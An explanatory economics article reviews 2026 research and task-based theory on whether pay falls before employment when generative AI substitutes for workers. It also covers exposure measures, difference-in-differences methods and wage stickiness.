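# Wages as an early indicator of AI labor substitution

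## What it would mean for pay to fall before jobs

Labor substitution occurs when machines take over work that employers used to pay people to do. The people who did that work may lose their jobs, or they may keep them and earn less than they otherwise would have. If lower pay usually came first, wage data would give forecasters and governments some warning of job losses. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, researchers have looked for both effects among workers whose tasks AI can do, and in the summer of 2026 they reported opposite findings.

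In July, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* from the investment firm Apollo, found that pay in heavily exposed occupations had fallen behind pay elsewhere, with no measurable change in employment. In August, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, reached a similar result with other data. The same month, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found the reverse in payroll records, where young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen far behind while base pay had hardly diverged. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, had already found that employment was down in the most exposed sectors and that pay was rising in exposed occupations that reward experience.

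This disagreement may come partly from different views of the economy and partly from the word "pay", which covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions at once.

### Price and quantity

When demand for a type of labor falls, the result can be lower pay, fewer jobs, or both. Suppose that, because of AI, firms need 10% fewer bookkeepers at the current wage. If bookkeepers have few other job options, most will accept lower pay rather than leave, and firms will keep more of them than planned because they cost less. If bookkeepers can easily move into other work, many will leave as soon as pay starts to fall, so pay will hardly fall and the number of bookkeepers will drop.

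Two numbers settle the split in the textbook version. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which firms cut employment when pay rises by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the job grows when pay rises by 1%. After a fall in demand of *d* percent,

fall in pay = *d* / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

fall in employment = supply elasticity × fall in pay

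Take *d* = 10 and a demand elasticity of 0.5. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, pay falls 10% and employment 5%. With a supply elasticity of 2, pay falls 4% and employment 8%. And if employers will not cut pay at all, the whole 10% lands on jobs. So lower pay with steady employment, and lower employment with steady pay, can both follow from the same technology. (This arithmetic gives only where pay and employment end up. It leaves open which of them gets there first.)

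### Which pay

Nominal pay is the number of dollars on the payslip, and real pay is that number adjusted for inflation. US real wages and salaries fell 0.4% in the year to June 2026 because raises trailed prices, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Edlich and Slok mention that almost every occupation in their data showed an increase before they adjusted for inflation. In this dispute, "falling pay" therefore usually means raises that have not kept up with prices or with other people's raises, rather than pay cuts in dollars.

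People also confuse the level of pay with its growth, which is the yearly rate of change. A one-time loss in the level costs workers much less than slower growth year after year. Edlich and Slok describe their headline figure of 6.7% as a decline in wage growth, but their equation estimates a loss in the level. Pay in exposed occupations over 2023–2025 was on average about 6.7% lower than it would have been if it had moved with pay elsewhere. If growth had been 6.7 points slower in each of those three years, these workers would have ended up nearly 20% behind.

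Pay for new positions should react sooner than the average for everyone in an occupation, since most people in the occupation agreed their terms in earlier years. If a fifth of an occupation starts new jobs in a given year at 10% less than before, the occupation's average falls by only 2%. Azar and colleagues give this as the reason their estimates for new positions are larger than their estimate for all workers. Pay for new positions can mean the posted wage, which an employer advertises for a vacancy, or the starting wage, which is the pay of a newly filled position. The starting wages Azar and colleagues use are partly modeled, because the data company Revelio infers them from job ads, salary websites, visa applications, a government survey and details of the position.

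Payroll records are exact and arrive monthly, but the payroll study uses base pay, which is contracted salary without bonuses, overtime, commissions, equity or tips. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these extras are largest in the high-income occupations most exposed to AI. An employer could cut bonuses without any change appearing in base pay.

Average pay also changes when the mix of workers does, which economists call a composition effect. If a firm employs 80 experienced workers at $50 an hour and 20 juniors at $30, its average wage is $46. If it stops replacing juniors and only 10 remain, the average rises almost 4%, to $47.78, although nobody has had a raise. A collapse in junior hiring can therefore hide a decline in what the firm would pay any given person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by examining people who stayed with one employer separately from new hires. 凤凰网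 notes that composition effects currently lower the national average, because high-paying technology and professional firms are laying people off while hotels, restaurants and health care do much of the hiring.

### Who is exposed

No national dataset records which workers AI has replaced or how much each worker uses it. Researchers instead score each occupation's exposure to AI, usually starting from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations. The scores come in two main kinds.

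One kind of measure rates what a language model could do. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate tasks against a rubric. In the version that most later studies use, a task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally important tasks rated 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would score 0.5. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. They did not predict when, or whether, employers would adopt the technology.

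The other kind starts from observed use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. In its measure of observed exposure, a task counts as covered if a model could in theory speed it up and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough of it. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the model gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

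Estimates of what AI could do differ widely from measures of what it is used for. Anthropic estimates that a model could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's traffic covers 33%. Authorizing drug refills gets the top theoretical rating, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Edlich and Slok calculate a correlation of 0.65 between the theoretical and observed scores across occupations. The scores agree fairly well, but an occupation can still be "exposed" in one study and unexposed in another.

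The choice of exposure measure does not explain the whole dispute. Azar and colleagues find the effect in pay and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find it in jobs, yet both start from the Eloundou ratings. Edlich and Slok use observed exposure.

Both kinds of score have known weaknesses. The ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023 and describe only feasibility. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that such measures leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that decide how fast employers adopt a tool. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, cites evidence in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that scores change substantially depending on which language model does the rating. Measures of observed use avoid some of these problems but cover only one company's customers. A third approach is to ask workers directly.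 Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Those users are not typical of the workforce either.

The MIT economist David Autor warns, in the report carried by 凤凰网, that a high exposure score alone also cannot predict whether pay or employment in an occupation will rise or fall, because it matters whether the technology takes over the expert part of the job or lowers the bar for entering it.

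### The before-and-after comparison

Most of the studies then use these scores to make the same comparison, called difference-in-differences. They measure how pay (or employment) changed in exposed occupations after November 2022 and subtract the change in less exposed occupations over the same period. The change in the less exposed group serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the exposed group without AI. The following example uses invented numbers.

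| Real hourly pay | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | $40.00 | $39.20 | −2% |
| Less exposed occupations | $25.00 | $25.75 | +3% |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −5 points |

The regression that Edlich and Slok run has this subtraction at its core:

log(real pay of occupation *i* in year *t*) = α + γ*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + β × (exposed*ᵢ* × after*ₜ*) + error

The term γ*ᵢ* accounts for permanent differences between occupations, such as programmers always earning more than cooks, and δ*ₜ* accounts for changes that affect every occupation in a given year. β is the extra change in exposed occupations after ChatGPT, about −0.05 in the table. Other studies use the exposure score itself instead of a yes-or-no cut-off and report the difference between an occupation near the bottom of the range and one near the top.

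Inflation in a given year is the same for both groups, so δ*ₜ* absorbs that too, and β is identical whether the researcher uses real or nominal pay. If prices in the example rose 10% over the three years, exposed workers' nominal pay rose from $40 to $43.12, but they lost purchasing power and fell behind other workers. Difference-in-differences measures only how far they fell behind.

The result is therefore a relative effect, not an estimate for the whole economy. Of the 5 points in the table, 2 are a loss to exposed workers and 3 are a gain to everyone else, which AI could also have caused. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute suggests, again in 凤凰网, that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and raise demand for other workers, which makes pay in exposed jobs look worse by comparison. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* reports that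 the data center boom has firms competing for electricians and construction workers, whose occupations have low exposure scores. The comparison can also understate the harm. If displaced office workers crowd into less exposed occupations and push pay down there, both groups lose and the difference between them shrinks toward zero. Azar and colleagues say their design cannot identify the aggregate effect of ChatGPT, and Anthropic accepts the same limit for its comparison of unemployment rates.

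The comparison also assumes parallel trends, meaning that pay in the two groups would have moved together without ChatGPT. If pay in the table's exposed occupations had already been falling by 1.5 points a year relative to the rest before 2022, three more years of that trend would produce 4.5 of the 5 points without any effect from AI. Researchers check for this by estimating the gap year by year and looking for movement before ChatGPT's release. Finding none does not rule out other shocks that arrived at about the same time and hit office work hardest. Candidates include the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022, technology firms unwinding a hiring spree, and remote work, which had changed many of the same jobs that score high on exposure.

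### What a leading indicator must do

A leading indicator is a measure that reliably changes before the outcome forecasters want to predict. Pay is a leading indicator of job losses only if it falls before employment in most cases where employment drops, and stays steady where no job losses follow.

Whether wages give early warning depends partly on when the data are published. Payroll records reach researchers within weeks, while the official wage statistics by occupation are annual. If wages fall six months before employment but the figures come out a year late, employment will already have fallen by the time they are published.

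Keeping false alarms low is harder than it sounds. Suppose 10 of 100 occupations are going to shed jobs, and pay drops beforehand in 8 of them. Suppose pay also drops for unrelated reasons in 18 of the other 90. The signal catches 8 of the 10 occupations that will lose jobs, but 18 of its 26 alarms are false. Pay can also weaken now for many unrelated reasons. For example, wage growth was unusually fast in the tight labor market after the pandemic and has been returning to its earlier pace. Forecasts of job loss also have a poor record. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that roughly a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

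A fall in pay can take the place of job losses instead of preceding them, because lower pay makes workers cheaper to keep. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group. But he thinks, according to 凤凰网, that AI's effect in the United States may end up being more in lower wages than in fewer jobs, because the labor market is fluid and the safety net is thin. If he is right, the pay gaps of 2026 are themselves the harm, and widespread layoffs need not follow. One way to test whether falling pay is an early sign of job losses is to check whether the occupations where pay slipped most go on to lose more jobs than others. Four years after ChatGPT, there has been little time for that to happen.

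## What task-based models predict for pay and employment

With so little data, expectations about whether pay or employment falls first rest largely on theory. Older growth theory helps little. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, in the simplest form of the model that Robert Solow popularized in the 1950s, every gain in productivity raises wages by the same proportion and the share of output paid to workers never changes, so the model cannot represent a technology that makes workers worse off. Most economists who study AI now use models in which production consists of many separate tasks and machines take them over a few at a time. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version, which *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* summarizes.

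### The wage equation

Suppose that producing the economy's output takes a large number of tasks. Line them up from 0 to 1, with the easiest ones for machines at the low end. Machines do every task below a threshold *I*, and people do everything above it, so when *I* is 0.30, machines do 30% of the tasks. Output *Y* combines the tasks according to

log *Y* = average, over all tasks, of log(amount of the task done)

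With this formula firms spend the same sum on every task, because if a task doubles in price they buy half as much of it. (More general versions drop this simplification.) People do a fraction 1 − *I* of the tasks, so they receive a fraction 1 − *I* of the spending. That fraction is the labor share. Dividing by the number of workers, *L*, gives the wage:

*w* = (1 − *I*) × *Y* / *L*

Pay is the labor share times output per worker, and a rise in *I* changes both. The labor share shrinks, because the same people now compete for a smaller set of tasks. This is the displacement effect. Output grows, because a firm hands a task to a machine only if the machine is cheaper, and the saving pays for more output. This is the productivity effect. If a worker does a task for $10 and a machine does it for $7, the same spending now buys 10/7 as much of that task. The newly automated tasks have a weight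 of Δ*I* in output, so log *Y* rises by Δ*I* × log(10/7). With the number of workers and the stock of machines unchanged, the two effects add up to

Δ log *w* ≈ −Δ*I* / (1 − *I*) + Δ*I* × log(cost with a worker / cost with a machine)

If *I* rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the labor share falls from 70% to 65%, and displacement alone lowers the wage by about 7.4%. (This is the exact change in logs. The equation gives 7.1% because it treats 1 − *I* as constant.) If machines do the new tasks 30% more cheaply than people did, the log of the cost ratio is 0.357, and the productivity effect raises the wage by 0.05 × 0.357, or about 1.8%. Overall, pay falls by 5.6%. If machines do them 90% more cheaply, the log of the cost ratio is 2.3, the productivity effect is about 11.5%, and pay rises by 4.1%.

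Automation that saves little money, which economists call "so-so" automation, is the worst kind for pay. A chatbot that costs slightly less than the clerk it replaces displaces as much labor as one that costs almost nothing, but it creates hardly any new income to spend on other work. An exposure score at best approximates Δ*I*, the increase in automated tasks, for an occupation. It doesn't measure the cost saving, which determines whether pay goes up or down.

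New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines counteract displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and it always raises the labor share. If firms in the example add enough of these tasks that the machines' share reaches only 0.32 instead of 0.35, displacement lowers pay by 2.9% rather than 7.4%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry data that employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, most of all in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

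New work may also pay better than old work. A 2026 working paper by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, finds that new tasks create demand for scarce expertise and that the people who do them earn a premium. Building factories during the Second World War, for example, seems to have helped local workers move into higher-paid and more expert jobs. New work is also the hardest term in the model to forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts which new occupations will appear.

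### When workers can leave

The basic model fixes the number of workers, *L*, and assumes they are all employed, so only pay can adjust in the example. The 5.6% is therefore not evidence that AI will lower pay without reducing employment.

To see how much depends on it, give workers a supply elasticity *e*. When some of them leave, each remaining worker has more machinery to work with, which pushes pay back up by *I* percent for every 1% fall in employment. The result is

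fall in pay = fall in pay with employment fixed / (1 + *e* × *I*)

fall in employment = *e* × fall in pay

If the starting fall in pay is 5.6% and *I* is 0.35, then with an elasticity of 0.5, pay falls 4.8% and employment falls 2.4%. With an elasticity of 2, pay falls 3.3% and employment falls 6.6%. If employers do not cut pay, employment has to fall by about 15% before the remaining workers are worth their old wage.

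Everyone in the model also earns the same wage, because displaced bookkeepers move into other work until pay is equal everywhere. Pay gaps like the one Edlich and Slok report can therefore appear only if workers cannot move easily between occupations or the type of worker in each occupation has changed.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that most task-based models compare the economy before a technology arrives with the economy after it has fully adjusted. These models leave out the adjustment itself, when workers go through unemployment or lack the skills for open jobs, and employers are slow to cut wages. Whether pay or employment changes first depends on how quickly employers change pay and how well workers can bargain.

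### Which tasks the machine takes

In the models so far, pay and employment move in the same direction. Demand for labor falls and both fall, or it rises and both rise. The history of office computers contains a clear counterexample, which Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, use to argue that the type of task matters as much as the number of tasks. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time in 1980 on routine procedures that computers later took over. By 2018 the two occupations had gone opposite ways:

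| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson explain this with two assumptions. The first is that tasks differ in expertise, meaning the training or know-how needed to do them. A person can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, so expertise raises pay and keeps out people who have less of it. The second is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and whoever holds the job must do all the ones that machines do not.

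Computers took over basic bookkeeping, the simple part of an accounting clerk's job, and left problem-solving and judgment. Fewer people qualified for the new mix of tasks, and they earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as working out prices or flagging items that had dropped below the government's support price, and left counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that work, so they entered the occupation and pay fell. Removing simple tasks from a job acts like a cut in the supply of qualified workers, while removing expert tasks acts like an increase.

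Autor and Thompson tested the idea beyond the two clerical occupations, using 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. To avoid relying on their own opinion of which jobs are difficult, they measured expertise by scoring the words in each task description. The scores reflect how rare a word is in ordinary English and how predictable its context is, since a word from plumbing or ornithology appears seldom and mostly in texts on that subject. These scores predict which occupations pay more. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018, matching tasks by meaning, to find which ones each occupation had lost, kept or gained. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay fell relative to other occupations and employment rose. The opposite happened in occupations that lost simple tasks.

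The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks on balance shrank, but their pay did not fall. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more. This is an awkward finding for anyone who hopes that wages will give early warning, because an occupation can lose both tasks and workers without any decline in pay. (The same paper does find lower pay in occupations whose routine tasks left them open to losing many tasks, so the evidence is not all one way.)

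Part of the 39% may be a composition effect, if the least expert accounting clerks were the ones who left. The theory predicts some of this, since a job that requires more expertise will be held by more expert people. Autor and Thompson also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because computers made each clerk far more productive and employers didn't want much more accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price.

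Pay gave the wrong signal about employment in both occupations after 1980. Inventory clerks' wages fell while their numbers nearly tripled, and accounting clerks' wages rose while half a million of their jobs disappeared. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes the accounting job as becoming "more selective, more specialized, and better paid," which benefits the clerks who kept their jobs.

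In the model, AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks it takes over, not just on how exposed the job is. A paralegal's remaining work becomes more expert if a language model takes over formatting and first drafts, but if it takes over legal research, many more people may be able to do what remains. Early data show hints of the same division. According to 凤凰网, the Dallas Fed's February 2026 analysis found no direct link between exposure and pay overall, but found signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

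### Pay that rises and then falls

The wage equation has another property that matters for a forecaster. The displacement term is Δ*I*/(1 − *I*), and it grows as *I* approaches 1, because each newly automated task is a larger part of what people still do. The productivity term has no such built-in growth. The cost saving that workers need in order to come out ahead therefore becomes harder to reach as automation spreads:

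| Share of tasks machines already do | For pay to rise, a machine must cost less than this share of a worker's cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 0.005% |

A technology with a constant advantage over human labor can thus raise pay for a long time and then start to lower it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove a version of this for a more general economy, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the amount of machinery is fixed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) Pay first rises with automation, because people are scarce and concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Past a certain point, too few of those tasks remain, so workers move into tasks that machines can also do, and an hour of labor is then worth only what a machine would produce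 in its place.

Pay can switch abruptly from rising to falling as automation advances. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and tasks are strong complements. Pay climbs to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines do a little over 80% of tasks. It then falls by about 85% as automation advances from roughly 83% to 91% of tasks. This returns pay to its starting level, although the economy now produces eleven times as much. Wage data from that economy would look consistently good until shortly before the peak.

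The fall in pay in the simple model depends on assuming a fixed stock of machines. If firms can build as many machines as they want at an unchanged cost, the displacement effect on pay disappears, and the 30% cost saving in the example raises pay by about 2.5% instead of lowering it by 5.6%. Korinek and Suh show that for any household that saves sensibly, pay ends up between these two extremes. They describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks and pay collapses, then recovers as investment catches up. In simulations where machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years, pay collapses and does not recover, however much people invest. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason why history may be a poor guide to that case. Earlier machines took over particular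 tasks in particular industries, and people moved to others, including new ones, but AI that could do everything would also do the new tasks.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, get a rise and then a fall from a different mechanism. They divide work into intelligence tasks, which a person could do remotely, and physical tasks, which require someone to be there. Teaching a class or performing surgery counts as physical. AI automates only the intelligence tasks, and the people who did them move into physical work. This has two effects on pay. More and cheaper intelligence makes physical workers more valuable, since a builder with better plans builds more. But the more people crowd into physical work, the less each one adds. With the authors' baseline numbers,

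Δ log *w* ≈ 1.67 × (Δ log output − Δ log share of workers in physical jobs)

Suppose automation raises the physical share of employment from 30% to 33%, a 10% increase. Pay then rises by about 3% if output grows by 12%, but falls by about 8% if output grows by only 5%.

In the model, pay cannot fall unless workers are moving into physical jobs, which reverses the usual idea of wages as an early indicator. Kording and Marinescu suggest checking for this shift. In November 2025, they cited research by Hampole and colleagues implying that the share of less exposed jobs, such as preparing and serving food, was if anything shrinking, because firms that did not use AI were growing more slowly. On that evidence, automation should have been raising pay. 凤凰网 reports a shift in hiring toward hotels, restaurants and health care in 2026. The model associates a shift in this direction with falling pay,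 though it has many other possible causes.

In the baseline simulation, pay peaks when about 37% of intelligence tasks are automated, according to Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon, but a Penn professor sees a way out*, a summary of a Business Insider interview with Marinescu. Kording and Marinescu's rough estimate is that computers had already automated about 14% by 2018, before language models, because routine jobs fell from 49% of cognitive jobs to 35%. But they picked two of the baseline's key weights to illustrate a rise followed by a fall. If physical work has a larger weight in output (0.35 instead of 0.20), pay never falls. It also never falls if the stock of AI doubles every six months, or even every two years, during the transition. It does fall if virtual services can easily replace physical ones. Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language account of the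 model, that the rise and fall depends on the parameters and is not a prediction.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use national accounts to estimate which side of the peak rich countries are on. They start from the identity above, that the wage is the labor share times output per unit of labor, and look for the labor share that gives the highest wage. They estimate that the actual labor share is above that level in all twelve countries they study, including the United States, so further automation would raise average pay. A 1% fall in the US labor share would go with a 2.4% higher wage. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

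That is the most optimistic result in this literature, but it has weak points. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars, and measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would change the answer. The US data also stop in 2019. Autor and Kausik note that the result assumes competitive markets. If the labor share fell because firms gained market power, they would expect wages to fall with it. The result also concerns average pay, which can rise while workers in some sectors lose. In Korinek and Suh's version with different kinds of workers, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation devalues the work of most others.

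When machines can do nearly all tasks, employment can collapse without a fall in average pay. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do every one of its core tasks. If machines can do a share *β* of all tasks, and a job has ten core tasks spread independently among them, the chance that machines can do the whole job is *β* to the tenth power. Jobs therefore survive a great deal of automation and then disappear quickly. When machines can do half of all tasks, 99.9% of such jobs still need a person. The figure is 65% at 90% of tasks, under 10% at 99%, and 1% at 99.9%. Near full automation, each further advance reduces the number of human jobs and total labor income in the same proportion, so these losses do not lower income per job. Pay for the people still working can hold up or even rise as the share of output going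 to labor approaches zero. Forecasters in that economy would get no warning from average wages and would have to count jobs.

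## What decides whether pay or employment moves first

Task models leave out the period of adjustment, so they cannot be used to predict whether pay or employment changes first. The order depends most on how quickly workers can leave and how readily employers cut pay.

Suppose again that firms want 10% fewer bookkeepers at the old wage and that the demand elasticity is 0.5. In the first months few bookkeepers can leave, because their experience counts for little in other fields and retraining takes time. A supply elasticity of 0.2 describes this period. Some years later many have retrained or retired, and students have chosen other subjects, so the elasticity might be 2. The formulas for price and quantity then give:

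| Situation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the shock, workers slow to leave | −14% | −3% |
| Years later, workers have had time to leave | −4% | −8% |
| Employers cannot cut pay at all | 0% | −10% |

If pay can adjust freely, most of its fall comes before most of the job losses. Pay then recovers as people leave the occupation, while employment keeps shrinking. Wages would be an excellent early indicator in this economy, but only at the start. A forecaster who began watching after the low point would see pay climb about 12% in an occupation that was still losing jobs.

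If employers cannot cut pay, all the job losses come at once. Small pay cuts prevent few of these losses. If pay falls by 2% in the first year, firms still want 9% fewer bookkeepers. Employment falls too far at first in this case, and firms rehire some people once pay has fallen by the full 4% needed.

The demand elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption. *The own-wage elasticity of labor demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2015) collects 1,334 estimates from 151 studies, and they differ considerably. Pay still moves first with an elasticity of 1. It is down 8% at first and 3% in the end, while employment is down 2% at first and 7% in the end.

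Labor supply matters more for whether pay or employment moves first, and it differs between occupations. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (2025) uses German workers' job moves to estimate how easily people can switch out of each occupation, and checks the estimates against licensing rules and task similarity. If pay can adjust, it should give a clearer warning in occupations whose skills don't transfer easily to others.

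The example also assumes that demand falls overnight. If AI spreads through bookkeeping over ten years, retirements and career choices may reduce the number of bookkeepers as fast as demand falls, and pay might never fall by close to 14%. Young people may also avoid the occupation before demand drops, and employers may then have to pay extra to attract workers (an obsolescence rent).

### Why employers rarely cut pay

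Wage stickiness matters most in the pay of new hires. A firm deciding whether to fill a position considers what the new person will cost over the years, regardless of what it pays current employees. If starting pay could fall freely, a drop in demand would not have to stop hiring.

Hazell and Taska (2023), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, tracked the pay that employers advertised for the same jobs between January 2010 and June 2020. In any given quarter, the advertised pay for a job had about a 12% chance of rising and a 4% chance of falling. Advertised pay rose by about 1.35% when a state's unemployment rate fell by one percentage point, but it did not fall when unemployment rose. The same pattern held after they adjusted pay for inflation and when they isolated drops in labor demand, the kind of shock that AI would cause.

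They could see this only because they tracked individual jobs. The average pay of new hires showed no sign of stickiness because the mix of jobs being filled changes so much. The studies of AI face the same problem. Azar and colleagues average advertised pay within each firm, occupation and metropolitan area, so a firm that advertised more of its lower-paid job titles within an occupation would appear to pay less.

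Hazell and Taska's sample covers only 0.8% of US vacancies, since most advertisements omit pay or appear only once, and the main recession it covers is the pandemic one. Advertised pay can also differ from what a new hire negotiates, though they found the same wage stickiness in occupations where bargaining is uncommon.

Firms also seldom cut the base pay of existing employees. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2021) found in payroll records that only 2% of workers who stayed in their jobs had their base pay cut in a given year, and about 35% had no change. But *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?* (Jardim, Solon and Vigdor, 2019) found that at least 20% of workers who stayed in their jobs in Washington State had a lower wage than a year earlier, in every year-long interval it examined between 2005 and 2015.

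Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as pay. Hazell and Taska point out that cuts make up around 5% of changes in base pay but around 25% of changes in total pay, which includes bonuses and overtime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure base pay, so they are looking at the part of pay that would move least even if AI were pushing total pay down.

The people who lose their jobs could in principle have kept them by accepting less. Davis and Krolikowski asked them about it for *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* (2025). They surveyed people in Illinois who had just started collecting unemployment benefits in the fall of 2018. Among those whose layoff was permanent, the share willing to have stayed another year at lower pay was as follows, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Pay cuts versus layoffs*, the two economists' own summary:

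| Size of the pay cut | Would have accepted it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 15% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 25% | 32% |

Yet fewer than 3% of the laid-off workers had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer. About a quarter of the layoffs looked avoidable, in that the worker would have accepted a cut and believed it would have saved the job. When asked why the employer never raised the subject, nearly 40% did not know, 36% thought a cut would not have saved the job, and 16% thought it would have hurt morale or driven away the best people. Among those who had lost union jobs, 45% said their contracts ruled out cuts. In an earlier version of the paper, Davis and Krolikowski reported that half of those who turned down the hypothetical cut had better options elsewhere, and 38% found it insulting.

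The survey's most useful finding for forecasting is that workers' pay rarely fell in the year before they were laid off. Fewer than 1.5% had taken a pay cut, more than half had seen no change, and 46% had received a raise. Only 9% of those invited responded, and workers may misjudge what would have saved their jobs. The survey also misses anyone whose job a pay cut saved. But if employers often tried pay cuts first, some would have failed to prevent layoffs, and those workers would have appeared in the sample.

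Sticky pay also changes how firms shrink. Using matched employer and worker records, Gabriel Ehrlich and Joshua Montes estimate that an average amount of stickiness raises a workplace's layoff rate by 3.3 percentage points, lowers its hiring rate by 2.0 points and lowers its quit rate by 7.4 points (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How sticky are wages in nominal terms?*, 2024). Quits presumably fall because people hold on to jobs that pay more than they could get elsewhere, so fewer leave on their own when the employer wants a smaller staff.

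A hiring freeze is still the easiest way for employers to cut staff. If one bookkeeper in six leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation shrinks by 10% in about seven months without layoffs. The freeze hurts people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe a similar pattern among young workers, whose employment in exposed occupations fell behind more through reduced hiring than through increased departures.

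Employers cut pay in some emergencies. *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many wage cuts occurred in three months of 2020 as in the whole Great Recession. Most of the cuts were short-lived, and they were concentrated at firms that also shed many jobs. Pay and employment fell together at these firms, so the cuts gave little warning of job losses and did not replace them.

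### How inflation lowers pay without a cut

An employer can reduce a salary's purchasing power by freezing it while prices rise. At 2% inflation, a freeze takes almost eight years to produce the 14% fall in the bookkeeper example. Between April 2021 and May 2023, US prices rose by more than 14%, so a freeze over that period would have lowered real pay by about 12%. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that real wages ended up about 4% below their earlier trend. ChatGPT was released near the end of that period, when real pay was already unusually low for reasons unrelated to AI.

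Inflation cancels out when comparing pay between occupations, so an occupation falls behind only when its raises are smaller than those in other occupations. If most workers get a 4% raise each year and bookkeepers get 1%, bookkeepers lose about 3 points of relative pay a year, or roughly 9 in three years, even though they get a raise every year.

Without outright cuts, bookkeepers' pay can fall behind no faster than everyone else's pay grows, so even a complete freeze would lower their relative pay by only 4 points in the first year. Employment has no such limit, since a firm can stop hiring in a week. Where employers avoid pay cuts, a large drop in labor demand should therefore show up in hiring well before it shows up fully in pay.

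### When fewer rivals are hiring

Wage stickiness concerns how often and how far employers adjust pay. How much they offer when they do adjust it depends on what each side could do without the other. Economists often describe this with a simple bargain in which worker and employer split the gain from working together. With an even split,

pay = (what the worker adds + worker's outside option − employer's fallback) / 2

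The employer's fallback is what the firm would earn from the position if the two sides did not agree. Suppose a bookkeeper adds $50 an hour to the firm's revenue and could earn $30 elsewhere, and the firm would earn nothing from the position if the bookkeeper quit. If the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, pay is $40. If AI leads other firms to stop hiring bookkeepers and the best alternative drops to $26, pay falls to $38. The employer has no reason to let anyone go, because each bookkeeper still adds $50 and now costs less.

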